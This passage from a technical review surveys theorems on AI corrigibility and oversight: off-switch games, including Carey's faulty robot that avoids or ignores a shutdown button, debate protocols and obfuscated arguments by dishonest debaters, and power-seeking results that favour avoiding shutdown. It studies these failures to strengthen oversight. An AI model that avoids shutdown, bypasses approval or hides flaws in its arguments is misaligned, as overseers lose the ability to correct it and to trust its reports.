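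So a conditional version of the theorem still holds for humans who make mistakes. Whether the robot waits depends on how reliable it thinks the human is and how uncertain it is about what the human wants.

### A programming error in the robot

So far the robot may be unsure what the human wants, but the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, dropped this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework from which assistance games developed.)

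In Carey's example, the human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and recommends one of two actions to the robot. The safe action is worth 1, and the risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 90 percent of cases, the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10 percent, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot's reward function values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

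The faulty robot therefore expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, and both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends and whatever it concludes about θ. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the human loses 50. This happens 5 percent of the time overall and contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. The other 95 percent can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected payoff is negative.

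Now suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky action but before it has done any damage. The faulty robot still expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores the order. It gives no probability to the action being bad, so the harm term in the original formula for Δ is zero, and because it thinks the human occasionally makes mistakes, it prefers not to obey.

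Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps at first. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. The human then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so the expected payoff is 0.9.

But a robot that knows about the hard-coding may try to avoid receiving the order. Carey adds a route to the risky outcome that bypasses the state where the button works. The faulty robot takes this route, which brings back the 5 percent chance of losing 50. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a working robot then shuts down too and the human gets 0. Utility indifference, which compensates the robot for what it loses by shutting down, works in this example if avoiding the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly, for instance by reusing the button's parts.

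Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a robot obey for a trial period while it tests how well its model predicts the human's recommendations. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying forever. Carey describes an error that this test misses, in which the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human recommends the good action every time during the trial, so the robot's predictions look perfect, but afterwards the robot always does the bad one.

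The original theorem still holds, because it assumes that the designers got the robot's model right. But people need a shutdown button mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the robot's prior and reward function contain large errors. The robot would also need a reason not to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

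### The cost of asking

In 2022 Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the main results also require that giving feedback not lower the human's utility, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In the hotel example, the confident robot gains only 0.5 by asking, so it books without asking if answering lowers Alice's utility by more than that. The less confident robot stops asking once the loss exceeds 8.

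Any loss of utility from communicating with the human, however small, can stop a robot from deferring, because a sufficiently confident robot expects to gain even less by asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if there is such a loss, a robot that is certain what the human wants never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

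### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

An advanced AI system would probably have information that its users lack. Garber and colleagues studied what happens then, keeping a rational human, a shared payoff and free feedback. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The robot has some code for the job, and only the robot knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

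| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. Always asking therefore has an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

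The robot and the human can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human then knows that the code is modern whenever the robot asks, and refuses if the version is 1.0 but agrees if it is 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so a robot that wants what the human wants will sometimes bypass the off switch, even though the human is perfectly rational.

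Garber and colleagues recover the old theorem under a weaker condition. Always asking is optimal if the robot's observations are redundant, meaning that they reveal nothing beyond what the human's observations reveal. The human therefore has to know at least as much as the robot, rather than everything, as the original game assumed. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the robot never needs to ask.

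Giving the human more information can make the robot ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always asks if the human can see only the first digit. If the human can see the whole version number, the robot asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the extra information allows a better division of labour, which involves less asking. Giving the robot less information can also make it ask less.

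Communication has similar effects. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is optimal again. But if the robot can only choose from a limited set of messages, adding one message to the set can make it switch from always asking to almost never asking.

If the two players coordinate perfectly, more information or communication never lowers their payoff. But if the human doesn't consider what the robot's question implies, more information can lower their payoff, so the robot might have a reason to keep the human less informed.

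By the payoffs in the table, the human is better off with a robot that runs legacy code without asking. Garber and colleagues still consider this a concern because a payoff function may omit some of what people care about.

### A robot that doesn't value information, or mishears the answer

Neth examines the assumptions that the off-switch theorem shares with Good's theorem. Learning isn't always worthwhile for an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, because the risk of misleading evidence may count for more than the benefit of accurate evidence. The same holds for some agents that use a set of probability distributions instead of one. People may have good reasons to build either kind of agent, because many people are themselves averse to risk or ambiguity.

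Good's theorem also fails for an agent that isn't certain it will update by Bayes' theorem. Any nonzero probability of updating in some other way creates situations in which the agent should refuse free information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real AI systems can at best approximate it, and a sufficiently advanced one would know this about itself.

Even a robot that meets all of Good's assumptions may not defer if it can mishear the answer. Take the confident robot, with a range of −10 to 90, and suppose it gets Alice's answer wrong with probability ε. Asking and doing as she seems to say is then worth

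0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

The value of deferring to Alice falls below 40, the value of booking outright, once her error rate ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. For the less confident robot, deferring remains better until ε reaches about 31 percent. The arithmetic is the same if Alice lies or is mistaken about what she wants.

Good's theorem still holds here, but it applies to learning Alice's answer, not to deferring to it. With an error rate of 2 percent, the confident robot expects to lose nothing by hearing the answer. But if the answer sounds like a no, the robot concludes that obeying probably isn't worthwhile and books the hotel anyway. The difference between learning and deferring didn't matter in the original game, because a robot that learned *U* was negative would always choose to stop.

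Neth's main objection is that deference now depends on the robot's prior. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from writing down a correct reward function, which they can't do. But a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to write down. A robot with a bad prior could be confident in a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange, and carry it out without asking.

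A robot with a good prior and an unreliable human should sometimes go ahead without deferring, judged by the robot's own expected utility. But we can't tell from its refusal to defer whether its prior is good or it is making a mistake like the one in Carey's example.

### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on uncertainty about preferences at all. The robot's utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

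1. Deference: +1 for asking, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the robot tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: ordinary usefulness, somewhere between −*B* and *B*.

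The weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller down the list, with gaps large enough that the lower parts can't outweigh the higher ones. For deference, the condition is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + *B*α₅.

For example, let *B* be 1 and the weights be 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the robot acts without approval, it loses 20 in deference and gains at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 from truthfulness, low impact and the task, so it asks for approval.

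Nayebi proves that, in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, every optimal policy asks whenever it can, preserves the switch, tells the truth and has minimal impact, and does the task as well as possible within those limits. This holds whatever each player knows and however irrational the human is. The result would also help with Carey's sign error if the error affected only the task reward, because the reward for deference outweighs the task reward whether the latter is positive or negative.

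Nayebi's result is a different theorem from the original. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived deference from the robot's wish to help and its uncertainty about how. Nayebi's robot defers because its designers reward deferring more than anything else. It no longer has to be uncertain, but the designers now have to get the reward for deferring right.

A robot that always asks could also be less useful. In the file-deletion game, it would get 1 instead of 7/4 if it could only ask. But Nayebi's robot can also send messages. If it truthfully reports which code it has, the human can approve exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs, for an average of 2. This solution still requires that feedback not reduce the payoff and that the human understand the report.

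Following human orders doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi proves that a robot can be fully corrigible and still harm the human on average, or help them without being corrigible. To show that his design doesn't harm the human on average, he also assumes that the human switches the robot off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown is itself harmless on average. So the robot defers even to an irrational human, but the guarantee of good outcomes still depends on the human being close to rational.

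Developers would have to train the five parts and would only get them approximately right. For a single decision, the probability that the robot acts without approval, lies or has too much impact is at most proportional to the errors in its utility and its planning. The analogous theorem for many rounds has much stricter conditions. It requires each safety margin to exceed

2*M*γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and *M* = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + *B*α₅. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, and *M* is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. The bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. With γ = 0.1 and ten rounds, that factor is about 1.1 billion, so the guarantee says almost nothing unless the errors are minute.

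Nayebi also considers attackers who modify the robot. No program can decide, for every possible modified agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), by contrast, starts with a trained AI system that may be unsafe and adds a control layer without retraining it. At each step, the layer chooses whether to let the system act or to ask, and at the same time a human chooses whether to trust it or to oversee it. The human can correct an action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the human oversees. This model drops two of the original assumptions, since asking and overseeing both carry a penalty and the game continues for many rounds.

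The main theorem requires two other assumptions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning there is a single function Φ such that whenever one player changes policy, that player's gain equals the change in Φ. The human's total value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. The second assumption is that this extra term doesn't fall when the AI stops asking in some state. So if the AI gains by acting without asking, neither Φ nor the extra term falls, and the human is no worse off.

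The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players the same reward. The conclusion then follows immediately, because whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI gains by not asking. For γ = 0.99 this bound is 400κ, so even a small difference in rewards can add up over a long interaction.

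The first experiment tested the method in a grid world with lava, which the original system had never encountered. The shared reward penalized stepping into lava, asking and overseeing. The simulated human corrected the system with random safe moves, so it could steer the system away from danger but not toward the goal. After training, violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and each player intervened 28 percent of the time. A second experiment used 144 tasks in which AI assistants operate tools such as smart locks and trading accounts. Two language models learned to coordinate on when to ask, but one of them played the human, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would behave.

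The original theorem showed that the robot has a reason to ask, while this theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a robot that gains by not asking does no harm. It also assumes that the robot shares the human's reward, which is not true of the faulty robot in Carey's example. The designers have to specify in advance which actions are unsafe, and the layer uses penalties for those actions to learn when to ask.

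### A human who can't rank the options

Benavoli and colleagues stay closest to the original argument. In their version, the human first tells the robot which options they prefer, and the robot uses these answers to estimate the human's utility function. As in the original, a robot that is unsure of the human's utility defers to a rational human, but it defers to a human who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain enough. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy answers each, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept approximate probabilities over possible utility functions often did.

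The off-switch game has also been analysed without the assumption that the human has complete preferences. Suppose Alice, the human, cares about comfort and money and can't rank a comfortable, expensive hotel against a cheap, plain one. If the robot insists on an answer, she might choose one today and the other tomorrow. She is perfectly rational, but the robot sees her as someone who makes mistakes. If it is certain of its estimate of her preferences, it won't defer to her. Developers often create this situation when they train language models on human judgements, because they usually require people to pick one of two answers.

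Benavoli and colleagues therefore let the human say that two options are incomparable, and the robot learns several utility functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better according to all of these functions. They regard this as essentially the same result as before, but it is weaker because acting without asking may also be undominated. Suppose booking the expensive hotel would gain Alice between 10 and 50 in comfort and cost her 20 in money. If the robot asks, she can't say that booking is better, so it doesn't book. Booking without asking would give her more comfort but less money, so neither choice dominates the other. The robot may therefore ask Alice or simply book the hotel, just as the drinker might take either the cocoa or the gamble.

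## AI safety via debate without unlimited computation for the debaters

In the off-switch game, the human only has to know whether one proposed action is good. Without help, nobody could know whether a thousand-page contract or a large program is good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting that help from a second AI system that argues against the first.

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, and nothing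 about the beaches or the weather. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, but experiments are needed to tell whether that is true in a given setting.

### What perfect debaters can prove to a weak judge

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alice wants *H* to output 1 and Bob wants it to output 0. With perfect play, Alice wins if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, for every reply *x*₁, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on until *H* outputs 1:

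∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. By a standard result in complexity theory, every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE has an *H* for which this formula is true exactly when the answer is yes. So for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge gets the right answer from a debate with optimal play. If a single AI system proposed solutions for the judge to check, the judge could handle only problems in the smaller class NP.

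Counting primes is a problem of this kind. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she says four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The four is correct, so Bob challenges the three. She divides it into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and he challenges the two. She says one is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16, and he challenges the second pair. She has to name a prime and picks 15. The judge checks that number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. A debate about how many primes there are among all numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits takes only about 1,000 rounds.

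Bob won because he knew the true count for every range. For numbers of 1,000 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for finding such a count takes on the order of 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The theorem assumes ideal debaters, who can find the best move however much computation it takes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

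### Errors that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who weren't good at physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they had studied.

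A dishonest debater can use a recipe from logic to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, as far as either debater knows, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then picks another uncertain statement *B* and defends *A* with two assertions, "if *B*, then *A*" and "if 'if *B*, then *A*' is true, then *A*". The other assertion is defended in the same way. There are now four assertions, still with exactly one false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024. An honest debater who has to challenge one of them will probably choose a true one and lose.

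The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Two honest arguments from the experiments had around 30 steps each with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a step to side with the honest debater. One reader suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert may suspect obfuscation because the approach feels messy to someone who has worked through many physics problems, and that is hard to justify to a layperson.

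The theorem still holds, since an honest debater with unlimited computation would find the false step and win. But limited debaters can't play optimally, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them wins. FairBot still cooperated with its copy after Critch limited its proof search, but limiting the debaters' computation can let the dishonest one win.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a randomized algorithm can check in polynomial time. An argument would have to be small enough for a debater to search it for flaws, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contained many flaws. They thought there were many important decisions that neither kind of argument could justify. Later theorems cover both kinds.

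### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) deals with small arguments. It requires the honest debater to have a winning strategy that takes polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. It models human judgement as an oracle that answers questions but can't be inspected. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, and only the judge asks real people.

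The debate concerns a procedure of *T* steps that both sides know, some of which call for human judgement. In its simplest form it has three stages:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step.
2. Bob accepts them all or names one that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

An honest Bob can find an error by carrying out the procedure himself and comparing the results. If the procedure takes *T* steps, each debater needs on the order of *T* log *T*, which is only slightly more. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is, so a lawyer could check a long contract by reading a few sentences. The theorem also allows cross-examination, in which the judge or a debater's opponent can question copies of the debater. These copies haven't seen the rest of the debate, so they can't adapt their story to it.

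The same method also limits how much the judge has to read. For a computation with a million logic gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and the judge reads 20 bits to see which gate Bob disputes and three more to check it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge can decide every problem that debate can efficiently decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computation.

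People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper has a second theorem for random human judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she excludes a study as flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree, say 75 percent. If Bob disputes that figure, the judge puts the question to many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

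This version needs a further condition, because small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up. If every human probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* times that amount. A procedure that asks one question and reports the answer meets this condition with any *K* above 1. A procedure that requires a yes to each of 1,000 questions needs a *K* above 600, because if people always say yes and we lower each probability to 99.9 percent, the chance of 1,000 yeses falls from 100 to 37 percent. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with *T*, so the method saves work only if *K* is much smaller than √*T*, which is about 32 here. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as printed requires tens of millions of answers, although a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified in Lean uses different constants.

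This version replaces one assumption with another and reaches a weaker conclusion. The debaters no longer need unlimited computation, but there must be an argument short enough for a debater to write out and for which a person could have checked every step. This requirement excludes the exponentially long arguments that made the original theorem attractive. It may also exclude much of what an AI system has learned from patterns in its training data, if the only explanation a person could follow is far longer than the system's own reasoning.

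### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

A debate that explores only one branch of a long argument again faces the problem of hidden errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address it by no longer asking Bob to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small payment if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
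2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false parts.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the original claim comes out true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
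5. Alice picks one part, and the game continues with that part as the new claim.

After *d* rounds of splitting, a human judges the last claim. The stakes rise by a factor ρ each round, and the designers choose ρ in advance.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts that must all be true. One part is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one part is false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are consistent, even though he gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low. If the judge checks that part, she has a 90 percent chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 0.9, so her expected gain is zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to name the false part and would usually have lost.

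Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten parts are true. Alice would then gain 0.1 every time, so Bob would be penalized for the lie. But with 1,000 parts she would gain only 0.001, which may be less than he gains by denying a true claim. The protocol therefore requires that the claim not depend too delicately on its parts.

The condition is called ρ-stability. If each part's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Take the claim that most of 99 studies find a drug effective:

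- If 66 studies support it, 17 of them have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The worst case is that exactly 17 are always wrong and each is equally likely to be among them. Each study then has about a 26 percent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.
- If only 50 studies support it, one error is enough. Each study may have just a 2 percent chance of being wrong while the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 50.

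A mathematical proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest verifying mathematical steps with Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found the mistake and repaired the proof, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out another weakness, which is that the preprint made arguments stable by taking majority votes over evidence that had to be independent. The corrected version doesn't use that construction.

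The corrected theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every part correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computation he has.
- For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps her average payoff to at most P(her answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where η is a margin of error.

If Alice is right 80 percent of the time, she can earn only about 80 percent of what an honest Alice is guaranteed, plus η. This second part doesn't require stability. An unstable but correct argument may lose, which makes the protocol less useful, but Bob can still defeat false arguments.

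An honest Bob doesn't have to know the truth about each part. He needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions, and the size of the circuit that computes them is of the order

*q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η²,

where *n* is the length of the question. The circuit can also consult Alice's own strategy at every step. With ten parts, 2^(3*q*) is already about a billion, so *q* has to stay small. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the truth. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, so the final circuit is small. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists without providing a way to construct him. Developers would have to hope that training finds him.

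The guarantee for training also has strict conditions. With ρ at 4 and five rounds of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that a trained Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time only if the splits are both stable and answerable on all but about two in a million questions.

### A simpler protocol and a lower limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), led by two of the researchers who repaired the proof, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim into parts and says which are true. If her split isn't ρ-stable at the answers she gave, Bob shows this and she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random and the debate continues on that part.

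Bob gives each part a weight, which sets his odds of picking it. He chooses the weights so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the ρ in the definition of stability. With 66 favourable studies, he gives each a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks a false part with a probability of at least 1/3.9. He doesn't have to know which parts are false or estimate how likely each is to be false.

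Over *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1/64, so Bob catches the claim with 99 percent probability in about 300 repetitions. Each repetition needs one human judgement, whereas checking the whole argument would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. An honest Alice always wins, but she must still be able to answer every part of the argument. The result removes two weaknesses of the 2025 theorem, because the guarantee holds for each individual question and Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

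The stability condition remains, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can avoid the queries to human judgement that it adds. If every split has a ρ of at least 4 and there are three rounds, a checker that is right 90 percent of the time needs more than 51 queries, counting those that Bob answers by prediction. In general, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to ρ^*d*. The proof treats human judgement as a black box and assumes that the questions at the ends of the branches are all different. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use fewer queries by exploiting a dishonest debater's limited computing power.

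*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater, because two AI systems may differ in ability and may both be dishonest. A single system can convince the judge if the result of the computation stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change. In one version, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to 1/ε, but the guarantee covers only cheating systems that run in polynomial time. The condition resembles stability, and developers could sometimes meet it by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Some such condition is necessary, because other researchers proved in 2025 that no single-system method works for every computation that consults a black box. The paper also gives a method for black boxes that are low-degree polynomials. This method can cover databases, but nobody has shown that human judgement is a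 low-degree polynomial.

### Tests with language models

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case, on problems from code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped a weaker model judge stronger ones better than consultancy did, but only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate. The theory assumes that each model comes close to its best response, but the trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training doesn't reliably reach the equilibria in which honesty is rewarded.

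## Power-seeking theorems beyond optimal policies

The theorems about debate assume that designers have given the debaters suitable rewards. Power-seeking theorems concern what an agent will do when we don't know its rewards or goals. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

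*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an early power-seeking theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent moves resources between separate regions of the universe. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it is willing to drain it, and it prefers to do so if the resources are worth more elsewhere. The theorem relies on detailed assumptions about how resources work. Most later theorems build on a more general model, in which power is the ability to achieve many different goals.

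### Measuring power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, study an agent in a Markov decision process. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*(*s*) is the discounted total reward an agent gets by starting in *s* and following an optimal policy. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can no longer influence. The expectation averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

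Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a terminal state, such as being switched off, the agent gets the same reward *r* forever. *V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) is then

γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = γ*r*/(1 − γ),

so POWER is the average of *r*, which is 1/2. Now take a state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It chooses whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this state has a POWER of 2/3. With *k* places to stay, all one step away or less, it would be *k*/(*k* + 1).

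Options that the agent can use only part of the time add less to its POWER. If it can visit the neighbouring state but must come straight back, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

### What "most reward functions" means

These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being switched off, that state would have a POWER of 1. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a comparison that doesn't depend on choosing one distribution.

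A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions produced by reassigning its values among the states. A claim such as "going right is better than going left" counts as holding for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions.

The example has two rooms that the agent can't leave once inside. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two states or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay in one of its states. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of the left-hand one, which is the symmetry condition. If we match up the states of the two rooms, the agent can imitate on the right anything it could do on the left.

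Now take a reward function *R* that makes left strictly better, and let *R*′ be the result of swapping the rewards of the matched states. Then

right under *R*′ ≥ left under *R* > right under *R* ≥ left under *R*′,

where "right under *R*′" means the value of going right with the rewards *R*′, and so on. So *R*′ makes right strictly better. Swapping again restores *R*, so two different exceptions never lead to the same *R*′. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one in the same orbit that favours right, and left can't be ahead in any orbit.

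Exact copies like this are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, for which only where they end up matters. For any single state in which an agent could stay forever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else, as long as other such states exist. This applies to shutdown, but it also applies to idling on one particular spot in a room. Shutdown is different because it is irreversible. A robot can cross the spot and move on, but to end up anywhere other than "off" it must avoid shutdown altogether.

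A route with more power can still be less likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one route leaves three final states open and has a POWER of 3/4. A second route leads more directly to two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. With independent random rewards, the more powerful route is optimal only if the third state is the best, which happens a third of the time.

The theorems have several idealizations:

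- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent always knows which state it is in.
- Its reward depends only on the state.
- Its policy is optimal.

Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more generally, but stressed that they had not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They also noted that counting permutations weights them all equally, although designers are more likely to choose some reward functions than others.

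Turner and colleagues had already seen a problem with assuming optimality. There is a policy by which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Suppose one door leads to two rooms that are easy to find, and another leads to one such room and two that an agent would find only by trying an astronomical number of actions. An ideal agent has a POWER of 2/3 behind the first door and 3/4 behind the second. An agent that can't find the hidden rooms still has 2/3 behind the first door, but only 1/2 behind the second. They therefore defined a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent can find, but they didn't prove their main results for it.

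### Retargetable decision procedures

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality. In their simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. A decision procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and gives each outcome some probability.

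The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if there is a permutation that turns every setting that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely. For a utility maximizer with the utilities 10, 5 and 0, two of the six possible assignments make death the best outcome. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit makes survival best (the numbers are for ghost, cherry and apple, in that order):

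| Death is best | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The table lists all six assignments, and four favour survival. The general proof works the same way. Suppose *k* settings in an orbit favour death, and each of *n* permutations turns all of them into settings that favour survival. If the *nk* resulting settings are all different, then at least *nk* settings favour survival, which is at least *n* times as many as favour death. In the table, *n* is 2.

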